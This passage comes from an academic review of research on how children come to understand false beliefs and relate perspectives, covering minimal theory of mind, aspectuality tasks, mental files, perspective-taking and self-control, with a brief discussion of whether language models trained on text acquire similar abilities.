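Davidson also used triangulation to explain what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. When someone reacts to a cow, the causes include the cow, the light between them, events at the person's eyes and the cow's ancestors. Davidson proposed that the thought is about the cause that two people's reactions share. This would matter for coordination, because two views conflict only if they are about the same thing. Ludwig objects that two people's reactions share many causes. When two viewers exclaim at the television news,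 the causes of both exclamations include the screen, the signal, the studio and the event being reported. Adding a second person is therefore not enough to determine what the two views are about.

### Taking a perspective and confronting two

Henrike Moll's distinction between taking and confronting perspectives makes Tomasello's sequence more precise. In the filter experiment, three-year-olds took the adult's perspective without confronting it with their own. Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022) argue in *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs* that children come to understand beliefs in the same two steps. Toddlers have a practical understanding of belief, which they use when interacting with a misinformed person. At four to five, children add a theoretical understanding, which lets them judge what someone believes and compare it with the facts.

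Moll and colleagues describe several experiments on the first step. In one, a speaker pointed at a closed box and said that there was a "modi" in it. If someone had swapped the contents without the speaker's knowledge, children of three and five took "modi" to mean the object that was no longer there. In a simpler version with 17-month-olds, a speaker who had missed the swap asked for the "sefo", and most infants fetched the object that had been moved. In another experiment, three-year-olds had to quickly put down a mat to soften a character's landing at the bottom of one of two slides. The first slide led to her ball and the second to where she had left it. If she had not seen the ball move, the children put the mat under the second slide.

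None of this requires the child to think that the other person is wrong. Moll and her colleagues compare what the child does with catching a ball. The catcher anticipates where the ball is going, but only while it is in the air, and makes no statement about it. Someone who says "The ball will end up in the tree" makes a prediction, which can be true or false and does not depend on taking part in the game. Three-year-olds asked where Max will look have to predict, and they quickly and confidently give the wrong answer. In another comparison, which they take from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, toddlers look through different pairs of glasses at different times but do not yet look at the glasses.

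The distinction also suggests why a single question about Max can require a child to consider two perspectives. Moll and colleagues argue that his belief conflicts so obviously with the facts that a child who states the belief has to face that conflict, even if nobody asks where the chocolate really is. They say the same of visual tasks in which the experimenter asks only how someone else sees a scene. A child who fetches the green object makes no such statement and does not need to consider her own view.

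This explanation competes with the mental files explanation, in which "the green one" helps because the words fit only the adult's view. An experimenter could compare the two by asking a three-year-old which object the adult would call green, without having her fetch anything. She should still do well if the wording is what helps, but badly if the difficulty lies in making judgements about other people's views.

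The evidence for the practical step is weaker than that for the theoretical one. Researchers have repeatedly confirmed that most children under four fail the standard task. Of the attempts to replicate the experiment in which 18-month-olds helped a man find his toy, two succeeded in part and one failed. Moll and colleagues themselves say "if replicable" when they interpret the experiments on helping and on the meaning of new words.

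Even if the results hold, they do not separate false-belief attribution from perspective coordination. A toddler who fetches the right object responds to the speaker's mistake without saying, or apparently thinking, that the speaker believes something false. According to Moll and colleagues, once children do attribute false beliefs, they do so by confronting perspectives. On this account, attributing false beliefs requires coordinating perspectives, though being sensitive to beliefs does not.

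### Apes, infants and the proposed sequence

*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (Sauciuc and Persson, 2023) collects findings from research on other species and on infants that do not fit Tomasello's account. In a standard test of joint attention, an experimenter points to one of two containers to show where the food is. Tomasello and his colleagues commonly report that human infants choose the right container and apes do not. But apes that grew up with much human contact do better than other apes, and some of the others learn to follow pointing after about a dozen trials. Wild chimpanzees also give more alarm calls when their companions have not noticed a threat, which looks like sharing information.

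Sauciuc and Persson also cite a study of human and chimpanzee infants in six settings, three for each species. The study counted any engagement with a partner about a shared topic as joint attention, and found no feature of it unique to humans. The smiles and alternating looks that psychologists had treated as signs of true joint attention were common in Western samples but not everywhere.

Tomasello could reply that this definition is broader than his, which requires both partners to be aware that they are attending together. But if the narrower form is rare in some human cultures, it can hardly be how all children come to understand belief, since children in every culture studied eventually pass the false-belief task. The ape findings are a weaker objection. They count against the claim that joint attention is unique to humans, but on his account the concept of belief comes from open disagreement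 in conversation, which apes do not have. The comparison between species is also confounded by age, as Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020) point out in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, because researchers have usually compared human infants and children with juvenile or adult apes.

A different difficulty is that some looking-time studies suggest infants represent false beliefs in their first year, before they can disagree with anyone in words. Roby and Scott (2016), in *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding*, accept that infants have this capacity. To explain why preschoolers with certain social experiences do better on the standard task, they propose that such experience helps children use the capacity by improving attention, inference, retrieval and the production of answers. Family conversation would then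 improve test results without creating the concept of belief. Correlations alone cannot decide between this proposal and Tomasello's, because both predict that children who talk more about minds will score better.

Moll, Nichols and Mackey agree with Tomasello that sharing attention and goals is central to human thought, but they question his timeline. He argues that at about three, children begin to think as members of a group and to see things from its "objective" standpoint, and he uses this change mainly to explain why three-year-olds fail. They think the account needs to explain what four- and five-year-olds have gained. They also doubt that three-year-olds think in terms of rival groups, since children of that age did not see that taking an opponent's beads would help them win the bead game. If children have an objective perspective at three, something else must delay their success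 by a year or more. Tomasello mentions executive function, the skills for controlling one's own attention and responses, but these also develop in a child who plays alone.

### Learning from disagreements without taking part in them

Even if Tomasello is right that all children come to understand belief by disagreeing with other people, the disagreements need not be part of what they understand. Most swimmers learned from a teacher, but the teacher is not part of the skill, and someone who taught themselves may swim just as well. Ludwig makes the general point that we find out which concepts a person has by looking at what they can do, not at how they became able to do it.

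This matters for a language model because it learned from the written record of other people's disagreements without taking part in them. The record includes court transcripts, letters to newspapers and novels in which the reader knows more than the hero. It also contains many sentences such as "She thought she knew, but she didn't", which Moll and colleagues consider especially helpful to children. While learning from this record, the model was never in the position of a child who looks for a ball or is contradicted by a sister.

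If taking part in disagreements is necessary for the ability itself, the model lacks the ability however well it answers questions about Max. If taking part is only how humans acquire the ability, a model might acquire it in another way. In a similar case, Kovač and colleagues recommend that AI researchers study how people work out what someone else intends them to think, an ability that helps people play the drawing game Pictionary, but they grant that a machine might play Pictionary without it. A machine that played well by some other method would not have the human ability just because it played well, so the example leaves open whether a machine can acquire that ability in another way.

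Davidson discussed the similar case of a heat-seeking missile. An observer who knew nothing about missiles might say that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it could do so by turning left. Davidson thought this was wrong because the desire and the belief were those of the people who built the missile. One could likewise say that the understanding behind a model's answer about Max belongs to the people who wrote the stories it learned from. But Davidson also reasoned that a missile lacks the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have. A language model has a much wider range than a missile, at least in words, so his verdict does not automatically apply to it.

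What a model learns from recorded disagreements also depends on what it needs to continue them. In a written quarrel about the ball, it can often predict each sibling's next line from that sibling's earlier lines. This requires switching between two perspectives but not relating them. If the story ends with the sister finding the ball under the bed and apologising, the model can predict the apology better if it has related both views to the same ball. Training on such text can therefore reward perspective coordination, but much of the text can be predicted without it.

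## Tracking beliefs without understanding them as perspectives

If much of a written quarrel is predictable without relating the two sides, perhaps much of what mistaken people do is predictable in the same way. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, give the most detailed account of how this could work. They ask what someone could represent that would let her keep track of other people's beliefs, including false ones, without representing them as beliefs. They compare this to avoiding poison. Someone with no idea of toxins can avoid a good deal of dangerous food by refusing whatever smells foul, so she tracks toxicity by tracking odour.

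### Predicting Max from where he last saw the chocolate

Their answer is a small set of principles called a minimal theory of mind. An observer who uses it sees people's movements as directed at goals, such as getting some chocolate, and tracks which objects a person "encounters", meaning roughly those that are close enough, well enough lit and unobstructed. A person cannot aim an action at an object they have never encountered. A person "registers" an object at the place where they most recently encountered it, and the registration is correct if the object is there. An action on an object succeeds only if the person registers it correctly. A person who acts on an object will act as if it were where they register it.

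An observer who applies these principles predicts Max's behavior correctly. Max last encountered his chocolate in the blue cupboard, so he registers it there. He doesn't see his mother move it to the green cupboard, so his registration stays the same, and the observer predicts that he will go to the blue cupboard when he comes back for it. If he stays in the kitchen and watches the move, he registers the chocolate in the green cupboard, and the observer predicts that he will go there. The observer therefore passes the true-belief control as well.

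The observer never represents a second perspective. Registration is a relation between a person, an object and a place. A traffic warden can note who left which car in which street without considering how the street looks to the drivers. The observer can even work out that Max will fail to find the chocolate, because it is no longer in the place she recorded. This is divergence detection, which only requires comparing the recorded place with the actual one.

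Butterfill and Apperly describe what someone *could* represent and do not claim that any particular creature works this way. They apply the idea to chimpanzees, among others. In one experiment, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee both watched a person hide food, and the person then moved it while the dominant's view was blocked. The subordinate went for the food more often than when the dominant had watched the move. It may have understood that the dominant had a false belief, but it could have done equally well by noting that the dominant had last encountered the food somewhere else.

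By Perner's standard, this observer has not attributed a belief to Max, but asking where Max will look does not reveal this.

### Clark Kent and Superman

A better test uses aspectuality. Linda may believe that Clark Kent weighs 80 kilograms without believing that Superman does, because she does not know that they are the same man. Registration does not depend on such knowledge. Anyone who registers Clark Kent in a house also registers Superman there, just as anyone standing to the left of Clark Kent is standing to the left of Superman.

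Rakoczy, Bergfeld and colleagues, in *Explicit Theory of Mind Is Even More Unified Than Previously Assumed* (2015), turn this into a story. Eve sees Clark Kent go into his house and later sees Superman fly out of it to the beach. If she doesn't know that they are the same man, she will think Clark Kent is still in the house. A mere tracker who does know this has a single record for the man, whom Eve last saw flying to the beach, and so answers that she will think he is at the beach.

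A tracker could get around this by keeping a separate record for each name. Eve last saw "Clark Kent" at the house and "Superman" heading for the beach, so the record for "Clark Kent" gives the right answer if she doesn't know they are the same person. If she does know, she will think Clark Kent is at the beach, but the record under his name will still list the house. A good test of aspectuality therefore needs to include both cases.

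### When children understand aspectuality

Apperly and Elizabeth Robinson began testing this with young children in 1998. They showed four- to six-year-olds an ordinary eraser and a rubber die that was also an eraser. A puppet called Heinz saw both objects but could not tell by looking that the die was an eraser. Most children correctly said that Heinz did not know this. But when the experimenter asked where Heinz would go to get an eraser, they chose the die as often as the ordinary eraser.

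Rakoczy and colleagues suspected that the task was hard for reasons unrelated to belief, because it involves two objects and a child has to work out which of them "an eraser" means. They therefore used only one object. In their first experiment, 60 four- and five-year-olds saw, for example, a soft toy bunny that became a carrot when turned inside out. A puppet called Susi saw the bunny go into box 1, then left. The experimenter turned the toy inside out and put it back. Susi returned, saw a carrot move from box 1 to box 2, and wanted her bunny. Children tended to say that she would look in box 1. Two other groups of children tended to say box 2. In one group, Susi wanted the carrot, and in the other, she had watched the experimenter turn the toy inside out.

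The children might have thought of the toy as a carrot with a bunny hidden inside, making this an ordinary task about two objects. A later experiment with 26 children ruled this out by using a pen that was also a rattle. The experimenter hid it in her hand and shook it while moving it. This task was no harder than the standard false-belief task, and the two correlated at 0.78, or 0.79 after controlling for age and vocabulary. The researchers conclude that children come to understand false belief and aspectuality together, at about four or five.

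In all of this evidence for early understanding, Susi doesn't know that the two things are the same object, so a child who kept a separate record for each name would pass. In the same year, Perner and colleagues tested 51 children between three and a half and seven, and added a condition in which Susi does know. Susi first saw a ball go into box 1. The experimenter then took it out, showed that it was also a rattle and put it back, either while Susi was away or in front of her. Finally, as Susi watched, he hid it in his hands and said that he had a rattle. He shook it and moved it to box 2. Susi should look for the ball in box 1 if she missed the demonstration, but in box 2 if she saw it.

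Twenty-four children passed the standard false-belief task but failed a second-order task, which asks what someone thinks about a state of mind, here whether Susi thinks she knows where a marble is. At least 80% of these children were right about the uninformed Susi, as Rakoczy's results would suggest, but only 20% were right about the informed Susi. A small replication gave almost the same figures for 21 children, 81% and 24%. Children who also passed the second-order task, typically at about six, did well with both versions of Susi.

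Perner and colleagues had predicted this result. On their account, the children in between keep a ball file and a rattle file for Susi but don't link them, so they never add information about the rattle to the ball file. They are much like the tracker who keeps a record for each name, except that they also know that Susi knows the ball is a rattle. Almost all of the children answered correctly when asked whether she knew this, but the children in between did not use it when predicting where she would look.

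In Rakoczy's control group, Susi watched the toy turn inside out. Of the ten children who passed the standard false-belief task, only five were right on their first bunny-type trial, compared with eight of the ten who failed it. The numbers are very small, but the difference is in the same direction as Perner's, even though the children in this group did well overall.

In a further study, Huemer and colleagues gave 129 children four versions of the Heinz problem and found that its difficulty depends on how Heinz learns about the die. Among the 70 who passed the standard task but not the second-order one, 47% were right in the original version. At least 73% were right if Heinz saw the die before the children learned that it was an eraser, or if he sat behind a screen and only heard someone say where "the die" was. All four versions have two possible erasers, so the ambiguity of "an eraser"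 does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that when Heinz looks at the die, children who already know both of its identities assume that both are available to him.

Rakoczy therefore thinks children come to understand aspectuality at four or five, when they also begin to pass the standard task, while Perner puts it at about six.

### Not seeing means getting it wrong

William Fabricius and his colleagues think that four- and five-year-olds do not understand belief. Hedger (2018), in *Seeing and Believing*, develops their account, in which children pass through three stages. Until about four, they expect people to look for things where the things actually are. From four to about six, they use "perceptual access reasoning", a rule that someone who sees what happens will get things right and someone who does not will get them wrong. They begin to reason about beliefs only after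 that.

The rule is enough to predict where Max will look. He did not see the move, so he will go to the wrong cupboard, and since there are only two, that must be the blue one. The rule needs even less information than registration, because a child who uses it only has to remember where the chocolate is now, not where Max put it.

For the same reason, it should lead children to answer wrongly when someone misses an event but ends up with a true belief. In the test that Fabricius and his colleagues published in 2010, a character puts an object in box 1 and leaves. Her sister takes it out, considers both boxes and puts it back in box 1. Three-year-olds correctly said that the character would look in box 1. Four- to six-year-olds, who passed the false-belief task, tended to say that she would look in the empty box, and only older children passed both tasks. A tracker would answer correctly,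 because the character last encountered the object in box 1. These errors are therefore as much evidence against belief tracking in four- and five-year-olds as against belief understanding.

Adding a third box should also reveal reliance on the rule, because the rule doesn't determine which of the two wrong boxes to choose. Hedger cites failures by four- and five-year-olds on such tests. Perner and a colleague reported that children of this age pass a suitably modified version, but Hedger doubts their findings.

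### Or is the question too easy?

Another explanation is that the older children understand belief but are puzzled by the question. Suppose an adult and a child have both watched Max see his chocolate being moved to the green cupboard, and the adult asks where Max will look for it. The answer is obvious, the adult knows it, and people seldom bring up beliefs unless somebody might be mistaken. A child old enough to notice this may suspect a trick and choose the other cupboard, whereas a three-year-old just says where the chocolate is.

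Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017), in *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks*, tested this explanation against its rivals. They gave 171 people, from three-year-olds to adults, either ordinary stories about a moved object or stories about an object with two identities. False-belief answers improved with age. On true-belief questions, three-year-olds and ten-year-olds did better than chance, but children of four, five and six did worse than chance. This happened even in the ordinary stories, where the character came back in time to watch the move. The seeing rule gives the right answer there, so it cannot explain the errors. Perner's unlinked files cannot explain them either, because the object has only one identity.

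They then told 101 children stories with two characters, one who knew about the change and one who did not, and asked what each character thought. Both questions now made sense because a character could be mistaken. Four- and six-year-olds did well on true and false beliefs alike, and those who were right about one tended to be right about the other. In the ordinary stories, four-year-olds answered both questions correctly about 68% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

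This is good evidence that earlier true-belief tests underestimated children, but it is less decisive against the seeing rule than Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy suggest. They point out that the informed character also left the room and came back, which on some versions of the rule should lead children to expect her to be wrong. But because one character watches the move and the other misses it, the story also encourages children to reason that the one who saw it will be right and the other wrong.

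The puzzling question does not explain all of Perner's results either. In another version of his experiment, the experimenter called the hidden object "a thing that rattles" instead of "a rattle". Susi was just as well informed and the question just as obvious, but at least 80% of the children who had struggled with "a rattle" were now right. The change of wording should not have helped if the obvious question were the only problem. The files explanation fits this result, and the puzzling question fits the errors in ordinary stories, so there may well be two difficulties. Telling children the two-character story with "a rattle" and an informed Susi, then asking where she would *look*, would help to separate them.

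### Infants who look in the right place

The case for tracking without understanding became much stronger in 2005, when Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds seemed to expect a person to act on a false belief. The infants saw a piece of toy melon go into one box while an adult watched, then move to another while she was away. Their looking times suggested that they expected her to reach into the first box. In *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds* (2007), Southgate, Senju and Csibra found that 25-month-olds looked ahead to where a person with a false belief was about to go.

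If infants understand belief, it is odd that three-year-olds fail when asked about it. Butterfill and Apperly's account explains this, because an infant who only tracks registrations would still expect the adult to reach into the old box. The account also predicts that infants can cope with mistakes about where a thing is but not about which thing it is. In support, Rakoczy and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Jason Low and Joseph Watts, in which looking behaviour was accurate for mistakes about location but not identity, while older children and adults answered questions about both correctly.

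One experiment seems to contradict the prediction. Rose Scott and Baillargeon showed 18-month-olds two toy penguins, one solid and one that came apart and could hold a key. When assembled, the second looked just like the first. The infants seemed to expect a person who saw it assembled to mistake it for the solid penguin and to look under a cover for the one that came apart. Butterfill and Apperly reply that the person's mistake is about what *kind* of penguin is in view. The infants only needed to suppose that the person reasoned "this is a solid one, and there is always one that comes apart, so that one must be under the cover". They did not need to understand that someone can take one individual for two.

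It is now less certain that infants can track false beliefs at all. Several teams have failed to reproduce the anticipatory looking in toddlers, older children and even adults. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, notes reviews that regard the evidence as fragile, but argues that most of the studies gave toddlers little reason to care what anyone believed. In the typical experiment, a stranger looks for an object. Beliefs matter more when someone throws away a bag containing another person's lunch, which is cruel if they knew the lunch was there but an honest mistake if they thought the bag was empty.

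*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, which was less demanding than a false-belief test. Many laboratories together tested whether people look ahead differently when a character knows where something is and when she does not. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. Toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where a character's goal would take her. The researchers leave open whether toddlers lack the ability or the method fails to bring it out. Either way, because the method did not detect a difference between knowledge and ignorance with this many toddlers, a positive result from the same method with a few dozen is weak evidence that toddlers follow false beliefs.

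Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 27-month-olds distinguished "know" from "think" and favoured the speaker who said "know". But a child can prefer confident speakers without understanding what a belief is.

### An infant with only one view

Victoria Southgate, who led the 2007 eye-tracking study, later proposed a different explanation in *Are Infants Altercentric?* (2020). She suggests that young infants prioritize what other people attend to and do not yet have a firm perspective of their own to compete with it. On this account, if a woman watches a toy go into a box and the toy is moved while she is away, the infant remembers the first location better than the second, despite having seen both. The infant therefore doesn't have to set aside its own knowledge to expect her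 to go to the first box. As a sense of self develops in the second year, the child's own view grows stronger and begins to interfere. This would explain why three-year-olds can fail where infants appear to succeed.

The proposal differs from minimal theory of mind in what it implies about the infant's own expectations. Someone who tracks registrations keeps the woman's record apart from the facts and should not confuse the two. On Southgate's view, infants may well make the other person's mistake themselves. A 2010 study by Ágnes Kovács and colleagues provides some evidence of this. Seven-month-olds had no reason to expect an object behind a screen, but they looked at it for less time if an onlooker wrongly expected it to be there, as though the onlooker's expectation had made it less surprising to them too. Like other findings from looking times, this would be more convincing with a solid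 record of replication.

If Southgate is right, infants' earliest success with false beliefs involves no coordination, because they hardly have a second view to coordinate. It would not involve false-belief attribution either, because an infant who shares the woman's expectation does not take it to be false. The practical understanding that Moll and colleagues credit to toddlers also falls short of false-belief attribution, because it does not include taking the belief to be false.

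### What the answer "blue" establishes

A child who passes both the standard task and its true-belief control shows that her answer depends on what Max witnessed. If she also picks the right cupboard out of three, and answers correctly when the chocolate is taken out and put back, she is tracking where Max last saw it rather than just expecting him to be wrong. This is useful, and may be enough for most everyday predictions. But it doesn't show that she thinks of Max as having a view of the chocolate, or that she could say how his view relates to hers. The same is true of a language model that gives these answers, and a model may also reach them through shortcuts that children don't use.

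A tracker can therefore pass the standard task without coordinating perspectives. Whether this separates false-belief attribution from coordination depends on how much attribution involves. If attribution only means predicting what a mistaken person will do, a tracker clearly does it without coordinating perspectives. If it includes understanding that Eve can think of one man in two ways without knowing it, a tracker is no longer an example of attribution without coordination. To be right about Eve both when she knows the secret and when she doesn't, a child has to treat "Clark Kent" and "Superman" as two ways of thinking of one man and work out whether Eve connects them, which is very close to perspective coordination. The more understanding of belief a test demands, the harder it is to pass without relating perspectives.

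## Whether children acquire the two abilities together

Perner's case for a shared ability depends heavily on the finding that children who can give a second name for a rabbit also tend to predict correctly where Max will look in the false-belief task. The correlation is fairly strong, but it is harder to judge how much it supports his case, because children get better at nearly everything between the ages of three and five.

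### The naming game and the false-belief task

Doherty and Perner cite eleven published experiments in which the same children, 513 in total, did both tasks. The correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.77, where 0 means that a child's result on one task doesn't help predict her result on the other and 1 means that it predicts it exactly. When the researchers controlled for age, or for age and verbal intelligence, the correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.59.

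In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older. To control for age, a researcher predicts each child's foot size and reading score from her age, then checks whether children who exceed the prediction on one also tend to exceed it on the other. For feet and reading, the correlation would almost disappear. If two tasks each correlate with age at 0.6, age alone would make them correlate with each other at 0.36 (0.6 times 0.6). If they actually correlate at 0.6, controlling for age leaves a correlation of about 0.38.

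The drop matters because any two skills that grow in the preschool years would be correlated to some extent, even if they were otherwise unrelated, and the correction removes that part of the correlation. The squared correlation gives the share of the variation in one task that goes with variation in the other. That share is 28% to 59% before the correction and about 8% to 35% after it. A share of 8% is small for two tasks that supposedly depend on the same new ability.

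But these are short tests with few questions, and a tired or distracted child may fail one she could otherwise pass, so even two tests of the same ability will disagree fairly often. Perner, Lang and Kloo (2002), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, gave 56 children two versions of the false-belief task, which correlated at only 0.59, with no correction for age. The naming game therefore correlates with the false-belief task about as strongly as two false-belief tasks correlate with each other, which is as much as Perner could expect.

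The result is less secure than it looks from the number of experiments, for two reasons. First, Doherty wrote or co-wrote five of the six publications in which they appeared, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who developed the game. Second, Doherty and Perner themselves discuss an awkward finding. In a study by Matthews, Lieven and Tomasello, children with an average age of three years and five months were slower to respond when someone who had been calling an object by one name switched to another. They recovered more quickly if the new name came from a new person. This suggests that they could connect the two names, although most children of that age should not yet be able to link files. Doherty and Perner reply, fairly, that about 45% of children pass the false-belief task at that age and that nobody knows how many of these particular children would have passed, but this leaves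 the question open.

### Identity statements

In the naming game, the puppet must not say what Tony says, and a child might fail because this odd rule confuses her. Perner, Mauer and Hildenbrand (2011), in *Identity*, looked for the same development in a task without the rule. A child is trying to find Mr Mueller, the owner of a lost bag, and has already heard about a firefighter. Then someone says, "Mr Mueller is the firefighter." An adult who hears this knows at once whom to give the bag to.

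The sentence is useful only to someone who can think of one man in two ways. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* gives the example of a driver who is also a tour guide. If each phrase contributed only the person it stands for, "the driver is the tour guide" would mean "person X is person X", and nobody would learn anything from it. On the mental files account, the child has to link her file for Mr Mueller with her file for the firefighter, and until she can, she thinks of the owner of the bag and the firefighter as two different men.

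Children start to make use of such statements at around four, and Huemer and colleagues count this among the abilities they master at the same time as the false-belief task. The finding is valuable because the bag task involves no mistaken person and no second viewpoint. If understanding belief only required learning about minds, there would be no obvious reason for children to develop it at the same time as they come to understand who the firefighter is.

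Horowitz (2015), in *Mistaken Identity*, argues that tests of identity statements have demand characteristics, which are features that suggest to the subject what answer the experimenter wants. If so, a child's answer may reflect how she interpreted the experimenter's intentions rather than whether she understood that two descriptions fit the same man.

### What Susan sees

If Level 2 visual perspective-taking and false-belief understanding both require relating two views of one thing, they should also correlate with each other. John Flavell and his colleagues reported such a correlation in 1986. *Visual perspective taking impairment in children with autistic spectrum disorder* (Hamilton, Brindley and Frith, 2009) tested the link by comparing 23 autistic children, who were likely to have trouble with false belief, with 60 typically developing children. The autistic children averaged eight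 years old but had the vocabulary of four-year-olds.

The experimenter put a toy, such as a panda, on a turntable and covered it with a flower pot. She placed a doll called Susan at another side of the table and asked, "When I lift the pot, which panda will Susan see?" The child pointed to one of four pictures, which showed the toy from the front, back, left and right. A control task without the doll also required some spatial imagination, but not about someone else's view. The experimenter turned the covered toy and asked which panda the child herself would see.

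The autistic children did better on the control task than typical children with the same vocabulary. On the task with Susan, they did no worse, but both groups were guessing. Compared with somewhat older typical children who were equally good at the control task, the autistic children were clearly worse at judging Susan's view, so their difficulty was not with imagining the panda turned.

Most of the children also took a set of theory-of-mind tests worth up to 13 points. Among the 60 who did, 22 of them autistic, theory-of-mind scores accounted for 18% of the variation in scores on the Susan task, a correlation of roughly 0.4. Age, vocabulary, diagnosis and skill at the control task did not reliably explain any more of the variation. Among the 38 typical children alone, theory-of-mind scores accounted for just under 12%, a correlation of about 0.34. Theory-of-mind scores were unrelated to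 performance on the control task.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that Level 2 perspective-taking belongs with understanding minds. Their data support a link, but a weaker one than the naming game does. Their theory-of-mind tests also included questions about desires and a game of hiding a penny, so the correlation is not with false belief alone. And the children did not acquire the two abilities together. The youngest typical children, who averaged just over four, scored 7 out of 13 on the theory-of-mind tests while still guessing about what Susan would see. Choosing among four pictures of a hidden toy is probably harder than saying whether a turtle is upside down, so this does not show that understanding belief comes before perspective-taking in general. But it does mean that children pass some Level 2 tasks at about four and others later.

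Two earlier studies had suggested the opposite. Reed and Peterson found in 1990 that autistic children had no difficulty with visual perspective tasks, including Level 2, but failed false-belief tasks, and Tan and Harris reported good Level 2 performance the following year. Hamilton and colleagues object that these children were more able, with average verbal ages of 7 and 8.5, and that the tasks were so easy that almost everyone in both groups passed. This explains why the autistic children looked no worse than the others, but not how children who failed the false-belief task could pass a Level 2 task at all, if the two depend on the same ability. They may have used only Level 1 reasoning, since a child can pick the right picture by asking herself "Can she see the panda's nose?" and then "Can she see its tail?" If they did not, Reed and Peterson's children are an example of perspective-taking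 without false-belief attribution.

### Self-control and memory

The most popular rival explanation is that the tasks are linked only because both require self-control and working memory. A child who hears about Max has to hold back the answer "green", which is where the chocolate is, and a child in the naming game has to hold back the word she has just heard. Both have to remember several things at once. If self-control and working memory improve at around four, children would start to pass both tasks at about that age, even if belief and naming were unrelated.

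The judging and colour versions of the naming game already count against the idea that younger children fail because they cannot hold back a word. They struggle with the judging version, where they have no word to hold back, and do well on the colour version, where they have to hold back a colour name. Doherty and Perner add two controls that children found comparatively easy. In one, the child had to switch between an object's name and its colour, and in the other, she had to name something the object could stand for in pretend play. Both demand about as much restraint as the original game, so children's difficulty is with accepting a second name for what the object is.

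Researchers had repeatedly found that children with better self-control do better on the false-belief task. Perner and colleagues asked whether this was because children must resist the temptation to say where the object really is. They used a story about identical twins who put a ball in a box. One twin goes to the kitchen for a glass of milk. The other moves the ball to a second box and then leaves too. Later their mother asks for the ball, and each twin goes to a different box. The experimenter asks whether the twin at the empty box is looking there because he stayed and played with the ball or because he left to drink some milk. The child has already seen him go to the wrong box, so she has no wrong prediction to suppress.

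To test self-control, the 56 children, aged three to six, sorted cards by colour and then sorted the same kind of cards by size or shape. Success at sorting correlated at 0.65 with success on the usual prediction task. If temptation were the reason for this correlation, the correlation with the twin story should have been much lower, but it was also 0.65. A second experiment with 73 children repeated the basic finding.

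An earlier study seemed to show that the twin story is far easier, with 67% of children choosing the right explanation and only 15% making the right prediction. Guessing probably accounts for most of that gap. A child who does not understand belief will usually predict wrongly, because she expects people to look where things are, but she will pick the right one of two explanations half the time. If 15% understand belief and half of the other 85% guess correctly, 57.5% will choose the right explanation, which is close to the 67% observed.

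So self-control correlates with understanding belief even when the test requires little self-control. This is a problem for the rival explanation, but it doesn't explain the link. Card sorting may itself involve looking at one thing in two ways, since the child has to treat a card first as red and then as big. But this fits poorly with the mental files theory, according to which "red" and "big" belong on a single file and should be no harder to handle than the two colours of a flower.

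Fizke, Barthel and colleagues (2014), in *Executive function plays a role in coordinating different perspectives*, suggest a better answer. They use a definition from Perner and others, in which two representations pose a perspective problem if their contents cannot be joined with "and" without saying whose view each one is. For example, "The chair is in front of the table and the table is in front of the chair" is a contradiction unless the first half describes the view from the door and the second the view from the window. False beliefs pose this problem, but so do desires that cannot both come true.

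In the first study, 45 children between 40 and 55 months old played a game with a puppet called Rudi. The child and Rudi shared a sticker book and wanted different stickers in it, and a rolling marble decided who got their way. The experimenter asked where each wanted the marble to go and, afterwards, whether each was happy or sad. In another version, two toy figures had the conflicting desires and the child only watched. The self-control test required the children to obey one puppet's commands and ignore another's.

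Across this study and a second one with more belief tasks, self-control was related to understanding both false beliefs and conflicting desires. The relation was strongest when one of the conflicting views was the child's own. If self-control mattered only because beliefs are supposed to be true and a false one is an exception, it should not have been related to understanding desires. Fizke and colleagues conclude that self-control helps children coordinate perspectives in general. On this view, self-control is part of how a child relates two views, so it does not compete with perspective coordination as an explanation.

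They also describe a version of the false-belief task in which the child has no view of her own to set aside. Someone hides an object in one of two identical boxes while a character watches, but the child cannot see which. The character leaves, someone swaps the boxes, and he comes back and points to where he thinks the object is. The child can work out that it must be in the other box. Children find this at least as hard as the standard task. This version makes other demands, since they have to reason backwards from his mistake, but one would expect them to find it easier if their only problem were setting aside what they know.

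### Teaching three-year-olds about misleading objects

These correlations don't show what causes what. Learning to relate perspectives may help children understand belief, understanding belief may help them relate perspectives, or talkative families may help with both. An experimenter can test for causes more directly by teaching some children one skill and seeing whether they improve at another.

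In *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003), Lohmann and Tomasello gave three-year-olds three training sessions. Some children talked with the experimenter about deceptive objects, which look like one thing and turn out to be another. They switched between the two ways of seeing each object without using words such as "think" and "know". Other children saw no deceptive objects but practised sentences like "She thinks that it's her book", which contain a clause that can be false while the whole sentence is true. A third group saw the deceptive objects without any talk about them, and a fourth had both the conversation and the sentence practice.

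The children who only saw the objects did not improve on false-belief tests, which shows that a child can see that an object has two appearances without learning anything about belief from it. Those who had the conversation improved, as did those who practised the sentences, and the children who had both improved most. This is evidence that talking about one object in two ways helps to cause an understanding of false belief, which a correlation could not show. It also fits Tomasello's view that children learn about belief in conversation.

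The conclusions are limited because the conversation is partly a lesson in false belief. A child who takes a bar of soap for a banana and then hears that it is soap has just had a false belief and found out about it. The conversation is also apparently not the only route to understanding belief, since the practice sentences worked without any deceptive objects.

In *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues also found a flaw in the design. The children who were supposed to hear only simple sentences in the conversation seem to have heard "Let's hear what he says" 16 times, a sentence with the grammar they were not meant to hear. The final tests in this and four similar studies also contained such sentences, so some children may have improved at understanding the question rather than at understanding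 belief.

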